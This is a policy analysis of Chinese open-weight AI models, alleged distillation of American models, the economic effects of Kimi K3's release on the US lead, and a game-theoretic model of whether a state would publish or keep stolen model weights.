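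Alibaba has benefited from wide adoption of its open models. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the company, people downloaded them more than 3 billion times in six months and built over 300,000 other models from them. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but even a small fraction of that total would be a large audience for Alibaba's paid cloud services.

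Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba has plenty of hardware for selling access to its models, and it has not always published the weights of its best ones. It kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model. In November 2026 it withheld Qwen4-Max, which it says beats Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A company under orders to flood the market with free models would probably not have changed course like this, or withheld the model likely to hurt American companies most.

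Meinhardt and colleagues call the Chinese state's support for open models substantial, though not the only cause of the models' success. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights if it wanted to.

Anthropic's report contains a further sign that the companies were acting on their own. Moonshot allegedly forwarded customer requests to Claude, including some from a user whom Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military. That user was analysing surveillance video of one person, including footage from cameras outside military sites. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded the work of engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police force. A government running the operation would surely have kept such material away from an American company. Officials may well have known that the companies were distilling Claude, but they probably did not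 know that this material was being sent to it.

### The case for deliberate undercutting

Daniel Francis (2026), who runs an American company that makes AI for the police, argues in *Palladium* magazine that open release works as an attack on the US industry. He writes that AI companies can spend more than half of their computing budget on research and training, and have to recover that money from customers. A firm that downloads a free model pays only to run it. If running costs are the same and training takes half the leader's budget, the firm could charge half the leader's price and still cover its computing costs. American companies would then have less reason to invest in new models, and the US military, which increasingly relies on those models, would eventually lose its advantage too.

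Francis says the strategy looks brilliant if one treats China as a single rational actor, but the releases suggest that it does not behave like one. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with each other as well as with American companies, and each free model lowers the prices the others can charge. A government bent on ruining US companies might accept the lost revenue, but nobody has produced an order, a subsidy tied to open release or an official's account of such a plan.

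The commercial explanation also covers more of the facts. It accounts for start-ups that publish because they lack chips, and for a cloud company that sometimes withholds its best model. The undercutting theory has trouble explaining why the cloud company would do that. It is more convincing as an explanation of why Beijing lets companies publish their models. Webster mostly stresses reputation and business, but also mentions that cheap, capable open models challenge the US giants' high prices and so give Chinese leaders a way to respond to American chip controls.

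The economic harm does not depend on anyone's intentions. Just Security argues that companies that distil American models and publish the results in effect subsidise the global AI market at American developers' expense. The size of that subsidy depends on how many customers will accept a model some months behind the best. Francis concedes that many may stay with American products. If they don't, he expects the US government to step in, and suggests that it help pay for training and keep the full versions of the strongest models for itself and its partners. Chinese undercutting would then have turned a commercial American industry into a state-funded military one, a poor result for China.

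### Beijing's policy on open weights

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai and said in his speech that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many listeners took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster is more cautious, because Xi went on to call for security and controllability, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates modern language models. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

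Draft rules from October do not settle the matter either. The commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with an exemption for technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The exemption would cover models that are already online, while other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. If the final rules cover the weights of new frontier models, officials could delay or refuse a release through licensing, without announcing a change of policy.

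Webster has considered what might lead them to do so. He doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks are a more likely trigger. A model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos could endanger Chinese systems, and China would get the blame if criminals used it to cause a disaster abroad. A demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might also alarm China's leaders, though they could respond by requiring better safeguards.

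Some Chinese experts told Webster that waiting is easier for China because it is behind. American companies will probably encounter any new kind of danger first, which would give Beijing some months to block a similar Chinese release. This suggests that Chinese leaders are comfortable with open weights partly because their country's models are not quite the best in the world. The policy has lasted through several near-frontier releases, but it might change if an open-weight Chinese model took the lead.

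### How close this comes to publication by a state

If the accusations are true, capability that American companies meant to control is now public in files that nobody can recall. A state that published stolen weights to erase a rival's lead would hope for the same result. But private companies, not the state, trained these models and published them under their own names, mostly for business reasons. The US agencies allege only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. A government that knows of a practice, could end it and praises the resulting openness shares some of the responsibility, but this is very different from an intelligence service stealing model weights and publishing them.

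A distilled model could take more customers from an American company than a stolen model of higher quality. A business that would never use stolen weights from an anonymous account can adopt Qwen3 under a standard licence, get support from the company that made it and expect a better version within months.

China has also faced little punishment for distillation so far. The September advisory asked American companies to detect distillation, give suspected distillers less useful answers and share information, but it included no penalties. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had drawn up a trade blacklist of more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, earlier in the year but did not use it because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Just Security wants the government to blacklist DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and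 to add financial sanctions if they keep distilling, but it acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

A model is hard to distil if its owner keeps it from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. As companies hold back more of their strongest models, developers of open models will have less to copy, and a state that wanted to make the best American capability available to everyone would probably have to steal the weights.

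## The release of Kimi K3 and its effect on the US lead

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to *Kimi K3*, an analysis in the newsletter Interconnects, no open-weight model had come so close to the best American ones since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The months after the release therefore give some idea of what a leader loses when anyone can download a model nearly as good as its own. They show only the economic effects, because Moonshot released its own model and no government had a theft to punish.

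### Size, scores and price

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot split most of them into groups called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token, so it uses about 104 billion weights at a time. This reduces the computation, but a host still has to keep all the weights in memory. They take up roughly 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. To serve many customers efficiently, Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis. Hobbyists ran LLaMA on laptops, but K3 is too large for that, so most users depend on a company that hosts it.

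The model card compares K3 with the two strongest American models then on sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are some of the results, with higher scores better:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Very hard questions, without tools (HLE-Full) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
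| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Finding facts online (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

Moonshot published 35 such comparisons at launch. K3 scored higher than Sol in 19 of them and higher than Fable 5 in 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the tests, and some of the comparisons probably favour K3. In one long programming test, for example, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker substitute on 35 per cent of the tasks. But outside testers also ranked K3 near the top. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave it 57.1 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, which put it fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

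Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that this was 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. The saving per finished task was smaller. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3 earned its scores at maximum effort, which typically meant using many more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests.

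### How free weights squeeze a leader

As Francis assumes in the argument about undercutting, a frontier developer's prices must cover training as well as running costs, while a company hosting free weights pays only to run them, plus any share of revenue that the model's owner demands. Once customers consider the free model good enough, the frontier developer must cut its price or lose them, and either way it has less money for its next model.

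Suppose a leader spends $5 billion on research and training for a model it will sell for six months. Customers buy 1,000 trillion tokens at a steady rate, paying $10 per million tokens, and running the model costs the leader $4 per million. The leader takes in $10 billion and spends $4 billion running the model. The remaining $6 billion covers the research and training and leaves a profit of $1 billion. Now suppose someone publishes an equally good model, and hosts with the same running costs offer it for $5 per million tokens.

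| Case | Left after running costs | Result after paying for training |
|---|---|---|
| No free rival | $6 billion | $1 billion profit |
| Leader keeps its price and loses 30% of its sales | $4.2 billion | $0.8 billion loss |
| Leader cuts its price to $8 and keeps its sales | $4 billion | $1 billion loss |
| Leader matches the $5 price from the first day | $1 billion | $4 billion loss |
| Leader sells alone for three months, then matches $5 | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion loss |

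Three months without a free rival are worth $2.5 billion to this leader, so the damage depends heavily on how soon the free model appears. If a state stole a model and published it the week it launched, the harm would be much greater than from a model like K3, which matched older American models. The example also leaves out new demand. If cutting the price to $8 increased sales by 25 per cent, the leader would break even.

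The newsletter Interconnects argues that open weights reduce a frontier company's earnings and also lower investors' estimates of its eventual value, so it raises less money. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Interconnects agrees with him about the mechanism but still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies.

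Prices can fall without many customers switching. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, argues that open weights cap prices even if most users never run a model themselves. A large customer can threaten to leave, and Fortune (2026) reported at K3's launch that businesses were already questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Prices and sales after the release

Prices did fall. In October Moonshot launched the improved Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10 per million tokens, a third less than K3. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was therefore charging $4 and $20 for its newest Opus model, a fifth less than it had charged for the weaker Opus 4.8 in July.

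K3 was only partly responsible, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have competed with each other anyway. Hosts of the free weights did not start a price war either, since a model this large is expensive to run even for a company that paid nothing to train it. Doubleword, one of these hosts, listed K3 at $3 and $15 for immediate answers, the same prices as Moonshot, and at half that for work it could do overnight.

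The price difference is much larger for older capabilities. Before K3 came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. A company that still relied on sales of Opus 4.5 would have been in serious trouble.

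Open models were already heavily used by August. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison exaggerates the shift, because the figures are months apart and leave out ChatGPT, and because a token from a cheap model brings in less money. Anthropic still had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion at the time, by Cloutier and colleagues' figures, though they thought K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could do many of the tasks that had produced it.

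Shares in rival Chinese developers fell after K3's launch. The fall reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior, but it makes sense because the companies most exposed are those whose own models are no better than K3, as with the free models that followed LLaMA. A state that published a stolen model to hurt the leader could likewise hurt its own developers first.

### How far behind K3 was

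Estimates of the American lead before K3 ranged from about three months to eight. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI rated the next leading open model, GLM-5.2 from June, level with an American model from December, a gap of six months, though it had found GLM-5.2's hacking ability only about four months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records the research group's May calculation that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

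The best-known figure for the gap, AISI's four to seven months, covers only hacking ability and comes from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap was narrowing before K3 appeared.

Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the general lead from 6–9 months to 3–5. Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind, and most likely six. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, later measured the gap on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. He counted the days from the release of the first proprietary model to score at least as high as an open model to the publication of the open model's weights. The gap for K3 was 95 days, so it matched what American customers could buy in late April.

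By that kind of measure, K3 barely shortened the US lead, since GLM-5.2 had been almost as close a month earlier. Open-weight models seem to stay a fairly steady distance behind the frontier, falling back when an American company releases something new and catching up with their own next release. K3 made a higher level of capability freely available, but American companies kept improving their own models.

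Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could take over the target, while K3 turned none into such attacks.

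GLM-5.3 soon went further than K3. Anthropic had kept its Mythos Preview model from the general public since April so that defenders could fix flaws first. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similar abilities were now available in GLM-5.3. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but independent results support their claim. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and Mythos Preview scored 165. They put the gap in October at six to seven months. Keeping Mythos Preview private had therefore given defenders about half a year to fix flaws.

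### The autumn models

American companies responded to K3 with better models. On 1 September, the best open model was five points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's general index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 by 11 November. The top score had risen five points in under three weeks, as much as the September gap between open and closed models.

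Moonshot kept up better than these figures suggest. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. K3's score of 57.1 in July came from an earlier version of the index, so the two models' scores are not comparable. When Moonshot published the new weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, and Fable 5.2 led it by 368 points to 337.

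K3.1 Pro's results were also uneven. It scored 65.7 per cent at command-line work, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. But on a test of rebuilding entire programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a leading commercial model.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the same base model as K3 and used much more computing power on the later stages of training. By Raschka's measure, K3 had matched the American frontier of late April and K3.1 Pro matched that of early September, so further training on an old base produced a gain equal to more than four months of American progress. This makes published weights more valuable than their scores at release suggest. A well-equipped developer that downloaded a stolen frontier model could improve it in the same way, though it would need good training data and skilled researchers, both of which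 Moonshot had.

### The argument in Washington

The US government had been considering restrictions on Chinese open models since 2025. According to Axios reporting quoted in Interconnects, the Commerce Department had thought about putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist and had circulated draft rules aimed at their open models. Officials also discussed an advisory to discourage American companies from using the models. Under another proposal, an American company could have hosted a Chinese model only if it guaranteed the model's security and accepted liability for a breach.

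K3 made these ideas more urgent. Axios reported that policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. Yet by September, Mozilla's technology chief had written that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla campaigns for open software and was pleased with the result.

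Much of American industry opposed restrictions, and the July letter from Nvidia, Dell and other companies defended open weights. Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware to anyone who wants to run a free model, and Dell's portal on Hugging Face lists a Dell server with Nvidia chips as compatible with K3. American AI companies therefore do not share one interest, and some would make money from the demand for hardware if a state published a stolen model.

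The strongest practical argument against a ban on using the weights is that foreign hackers would still have them, as Interconnects points out, while American defenders would be left with models whose safeguards often refuse security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied in that article that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. He is probably right about hospitals, but that is an argument for stopping a dangerous model before its release, because a ban on using weights that are already online would not make hospitals safer.

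A ban could protect American companies' sales at home, but customers elsewhere would keep using the free models. The United States has also begun to compete with free models of its own. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, but by Raschka's measure Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

### Which parts of the lead remained

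K3 ended American control over roughly the level of capability that the best American models had offered in April. Anyone with the hardware could now run a model that good, and no American company could cut them off, monitor their use or charge them for it. A foreign government worried about losing access to Claude or GPT could run K3 on its own machines as a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling better models when Kimi K3's weights became public. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release a model, so the true lead may be some months longer than comparisons of public models show.

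K3's release also did not change the distribution of computing power. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot ran so short of computing power that it had to stop accepting new subscribers. Free weights may even favour whoever has the most chips, because American hosts can run K3 for more customers than Moonshot can.

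A model with good scores was not always a good product. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Frontier companies also sell finished tools that a customer can use the same day. A business that downloads weights has to build such tools or find someone who will, and Interconnects expects this to take most businesses a very long time.

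Some know-how became public, but only because Moonshot chose to share it. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company released the weights along with a technical report, software that makes the model run faster, and tools for running AI agents at scale. A thief who had copied only the weights would have none of this to publish, and the first people to download them would have to work out for themselves how to run the model well.

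## What the cases imply for the choice between publishing and keeping

In all six cases, someone put material online that its holder could have kept. The table compares them. "Secrecy value" means how much of the material's usefulness to its holder depended on others not having it.

| Case | Material | Secrecy value | Ageing | Who gained | Cost to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic emails, 2016 | Emails and strategy papers | Low | Little electoral use after 8 November | Trump's campaign; Russia, if it wanted disorder | 35 expulsions, sanctions, criminal charges |
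| Macron files, 2017 | Campaign emails, some of them forged | Low | Two days until the vote | Almost nobody | US charges after three years, a French accusation after eight |
| NSA tools, 2016–17 | Working exploits | High at first | Fast against careful targets, slow against neglected computers | North Korea, the GRU, criminals | None known |
| LLaMA and miqu, 2023–24 | Weights of restricted models | Low for the leakers | Stronger models from the same companies within one to five months | Hobbyists, and Meta itself | None known |
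| Chinese models allegedly distilled from US ones | Weights of the developers' own models | Moderate | New versions every few months | The developers and their users | A US advisory and threats of sanctions |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Weights of Moonshot's best model | Moderate | A better version from Moonshot in about three months | Moonshot, hosting companies, users | Some lost sales, US accusations |

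Most of the publishers gave up little by publishing. The GRU could still use what it had learned from the emails, and whoever posted LLaMA had no business that depended on it. The Shadow Brokers also gave up less than it might seem when they released the NSA's EternalBlue, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier and the exploit had already lost much of its value to a spy agency. The two Chinese groups that had NSA exploits before the flaws were fixed used them and kept them secret.

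Kimi K3 is the clearest exception, because Moonshot was selling access to the model it gave away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that free weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's computing infrastructure. But a state that published a stolen model anonymously would get only the same spread, not the credit that Moonshot gets for every copy.

The penalties bore little relation to the damage. The NSA tools contributed to billions of dollars of losses, and nobody has publicly punished the publisher. The emails did far less measurable harm but led to expulsions and sanctions, because investigators could prove who was behind them. A state deciding whether to publish would therefore have to consider whether the leak could be traced to it at least as much as the harm it would do.

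These cases show what a state would have to consider, but only a calculation can show which choice those considerations might favor. The cases also cannot show how often states choose to publish, because a state that keeps what it stole usually goes unnoticed.

### The Axelrod–Iliev model

Governments face a similar choice with exploits, which may stop working once a victim notices them. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, describe this choice mathematically. They imagine a state that has a secret way into a rival's computers, which they call a resource, and decides each year whether to use it. The model has five main terms:

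- **Stakes (s)** are what the state would gain by using the resource now. The state knows this year's stakes but can only estimate how likely each level is in later years.
- **The Threshold (T)** is the lowest level of stakes at which the state will act.
- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work next year if the state does not use it.
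- **The discount rate (w)** is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.

If G(T) is the average gain in years when the stakes reach the Threshold, the resource has a value V of

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first half of the formula covers years when the state acts. It collects the gain and may still have a working resource afterwards. The second half covers years when it waits. Solving for V gives

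V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The state should choose the Threshold that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. With a Persistence of 0.8 and a Stealth of 0.4, V is 5.47 for a state that acts every year and 2.94 for one that waits for a 6. The best policy is to act on a 3 or higher, which gives 5.77. If Stealth rises to 0.8, acting does not make the state more likely to lose the resource, so it should act every year. It should also act at once if Persistence is very low, because it will probably lose the resource anyway.

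A state that publishes something uses up all its secrecy at once, so publishing is the limiting case in which Stealth is zero and the term wSV disappears. In the die example, with Persistence still at 0.8, the best possible value falls from 5.77 to 3.95, but the state should still act on a 3 or higher. The threshold rises if rare events matter much more than ordinary ones. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a state with a Stealth of zero should wait for a face worth 16 or 32.

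The same reasoning fits the GRU's decision to hold Podesta's emails until the last month before the vote.

Stolen weights lose value faster than browser exploits do. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on Chrome and Firefox which found that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the browsers' flaws over three years. An exploit for such a flaw has a Persistence close to 1. If a stolen model loses 15 per cent of its value each month, only 14 per cent is left after a year. When Persistence is this low, the best choice under the formula is to act immediately, whatever the stakes.

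Most thieves should ignore that recommendation. An exploit gives its holder nothing until it is used, but a state that keeps a stolen model can run it every day. The model's owner cannot see this private use, so its Stealth is very high. A calculation for weights has to include the steady benefit of running the model.

One of the four real cases that Axelrod and Iliev compare with their model shows how a state that published stolen weights could lose more than the weights themselves. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, stopped selling them. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat as effectively again. Axelrod and Iliev think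 China should have waited for a more important dispute. A state that published stolen weights would similarly alert every AI developer to the danger and make the next theft harder.

The case is also a reason not to treat the model as a prediction, since China did not do what the model recommends. The model fits the other three cases, but Axelrod and Iliev had to judge the stakes afterwards, and almost any decision can look sensible if the stakes are inferred from it. To explain Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, for example, they presumed that Iran felt a need to show that it was not passive.

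### An illustrative calculation

The calculation below adapts the idea to model weights. The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured what a stolen frontier model is worth to a state. One unit is the extra benefit a well-equipped state gets in the first month when it is the only thief with the model, compared with when everyone has it.

A state should publish if

G − pC > u ÷ (1 − q)

Here G is the one-off gain from publishing, p is the probability of retaliation and C is the cost of that retaliation. On the right-hand side, u is the monthly value that publication would destroy, and q is the share of it that survives from one month to the next. That side is the total over all future months, u + (u × q) + (u × q²) and so on.

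Suppose G is 3, p is 0.5, C is 2 and q is 0.85. The expected loss from retaliation is 1, so the net gain from publishing is 2. Keeping the model is worth 6.7 if u is 1, so the state should keep it, but only 0.67 if u is 0.1, in which case the state should publish. The two options are equal when u is 0.3.

A state can make heavy use of a stolen model and still have a low u, because it keeps the model after publishing it and loses only the benefits that depended on secrecy. Those benefits may be very small if its rivals already have something similar, or if the owner has discovered the theft and shut the thief out. A state without the chips to run the model also has little to lose.

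The next table shows which changes reverse the decision. Where a row does not mention an input, it has the value given above.

| Inputs | Net gain from publishing | Value of keeping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 2 | 6.7 | Keep |
| u = 1, and the gain G is 8 | 7 | 6.7 | Publish, narrowly |
| u = 0.1 | 2 | 0.67 | Publish |
| u = 0.1, and retaliation is certain | 1 | 0.67 | Publish |
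| u = 0.1, and retaliation costs 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Keep, narrowly |
| u = 0.1, and silence preserves an even chance of another theft worth 3 | 2 | 2.2 | Keep, narrowly |
| u = 0.2 | 2 | 1.3 | Publish |
| u = 0.2, and the model ages more slowly (q = 0.93) | 2 | 2.9 | Keep |

The decision depends most on u. For a state that would lose a great deal of secrecy value, publishing makes sense only if the gain from it more than doubles. For a state with little to lose, a punishment of 2 would not prevent publication even if retaliation were certain. At even odds of retaliation, the punishment would have to exceed 4.7. A government that wants to deter such a state therefore needs a severe penalty as well as good evidence of who was responsible.

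The possibility of another theft matters almost as much. A state with poor hardware may gain nothing from today's model but still value its access to the developer's network, particularly if it expects to have better hardware next year. Publication would probably end that access. In the table, an even chance of one more useful theft is enough to change the decision from publishing to keeping.

The choice of q is the easiest to check against evidence. At 0.85, the model's secrecy value halves in a little over four months, which is close to the time free models have recently needed to catch up in one field, hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that in AISI's tests GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months before GLM-5.2. Some secrecy value may remain after free models catch up, because the thief may still be ahead on some tasks. Clark notes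 that the gap was longer when models had to complete extended attacks. A state that wants a model for long hacking operations might therefore keep its advantage for longer than one that wants help with ordinary programming.

The rate also changes over time, because the gap that AISI measures has narrowed since 2025. If secrecy value halves in ten months, as the widest gap in 2025 suggests, q is about 0.93. If it halves in four, q is about 0.84. The last two rows of the table show that this difference alone can reverse the decision for a state with a u of 0.2. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that distillation significantly speeds up development in China, it also shortens how long a thief can hope to keep a stolen model's abilities to itself.

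A stolen model also falls behind as its owner builds better ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. The institute's November 2025 estimate was eight months, and two later models exceeded both trends. A thief with last winter's model might still be ahead of everyone who relies on free models, but it would be well behind the company it robbed.

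### How ageing affects the timing

The calculation so far has treated G as fixed, which makes publishing a fast-ageing model look better than it is. If a model will soon be out of date, keeping it secret is worth less, but publishing it also does less damage.

Suppose that publication would harm the rival, to the state's benefit, by d units in the first month, and that this monthly harm then fades at the same rate as the secrecy value. The total gain G is then d ÷ (1 − q), and the state should publish if

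(d − u) ÷ (1 − q) > pC

With d at 0.45 and q at 0.85, G is 3 as before. For a state with a u of 0.1, the left-hand side is 2.3, which exceeds the expected punishment of 1, so the state should publish. But if the model loses half its value each month, the left-hand side falls to 0.7 and the state should keep the model. Faster ageing now makes publication less attractive, the reverse of what happened when G was fixed. The punishment is the same however quickly the model ages, so a model with a short useful life may not be worth publishing.

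A state with a u of 1 should not publish the weights, however fast they age, because each month of secrecy is worth more to it than a month of harm to the rival.

If u and d shrink at the same rate, the state also has no reason to use the model privately for a while and publish it later. By waiting a month, it gains u and loses d, and whichever is larger today will still be larger next month. It should therefore publish at once if d is larger and never publish if u is larger. Delay would reduce the gain from publishing but not the risk of punishment. After six months, for instance, a gain of 3 would have shrunk to 1.1, barely more than the expected punishment.

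Waiting to publish makes sense when the harm from publishing lasts longer than the value of secrecy. This is more likely if the state wants disorder, since criminals can go on using an old model. Suppose the harm begins at 0.09 a month and shrinks by 3 per cent monthly, which again gives a total of 3. A state with a u of 1 should then keep the model for about a year and a half. By then, publishing would bring a net gain of 0.7, while further secrecy would be worth only 0.4. The whole plan is worth 7.0, slightly more than the 6.7 from keeping the model forever.

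In Schneier's theory of the Shadow Brokers, a state likewise used the NSA's tools until they were worth more as a way to embarrass the agency. But publishing at the end has only a small advantage in this example, and a slightly heavier punishment would remove it. A government might also expect that, after eighteen months, free models would let criminals do most of the same things even if it published nothing.

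A coming election or crisis could also justify a delay, but only if it would make the release much more damaging. If the damage a release would do falls by 15 per cent a month, 38 per cent of it remains after six months. A state that gets nothing from private use should therefore wait that long only if the event would make the release more than 2.6 times as damaging as it would be on an ordinary day.

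The state could publish sooner if the owner discovers the theft. If the owner removes the thief from its network, so that u drops from 1 to 0.2, keeping the model is worth 1.3, less than the net gain of 2 from publishing. A developer that finds a thief in its systems should therefore consider that the thief may publish soon. But the discovery may also reveal who the thief is. If that raises the chance of retaliation from 0.5 to 0.9, the net gain from publishing falls to 1.2 and the state does slightly better by keeping the model. Telling the thief's government privately that investigators know who did it might then help prevent publication.

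### Followers in patent races

Economists and legal scholars have studied a related but legal business tactic. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, but only on something new and not obvious from what the public already knows. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, argued that a company losing a patent race may do best to publish its own research. If a leader has designed a chip 10 per cent faster than any other, a follower might block the patent by publishing a design that is 5 per cent faster, because the leader's remaining improvement could then count as obvious.

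In Parchomovsky's model, two companies compete to develop a drug. The company that gets the patent earns $20 and the other earns nothing, but if publication blocks the patent, each earns $8. He represents research as rolls of a die, and the leader has the better die. If neither company can publish, the follower earns $2.39 on average and the leader $6.11. If both can, the follower's average profit rises by almost 5 per cent, to $2.50, and the leader's falls by more than 30 per cent, to $4.16.

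The follower gains very little in that example, and the gain depends on having only one competitor. Parchomovsky acknowledges that publication lets every other company use the research too, so the real profit could be much lower than $8. If it were $7.50, the follower would be better off if no company could publish. It would still publish once it was about to lose, since $7.50 is better than nothing.

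That last comparison explains why publishing suits a follower in a patent race better than it suits most thieves of model weights. Once the leader has the patent, the follower can't legally sell the drug, so its private research is worth little, and u in the earlier calculation is close to zero. A state that steals weights can use them regardless of the law, so it would give up more by publishing.

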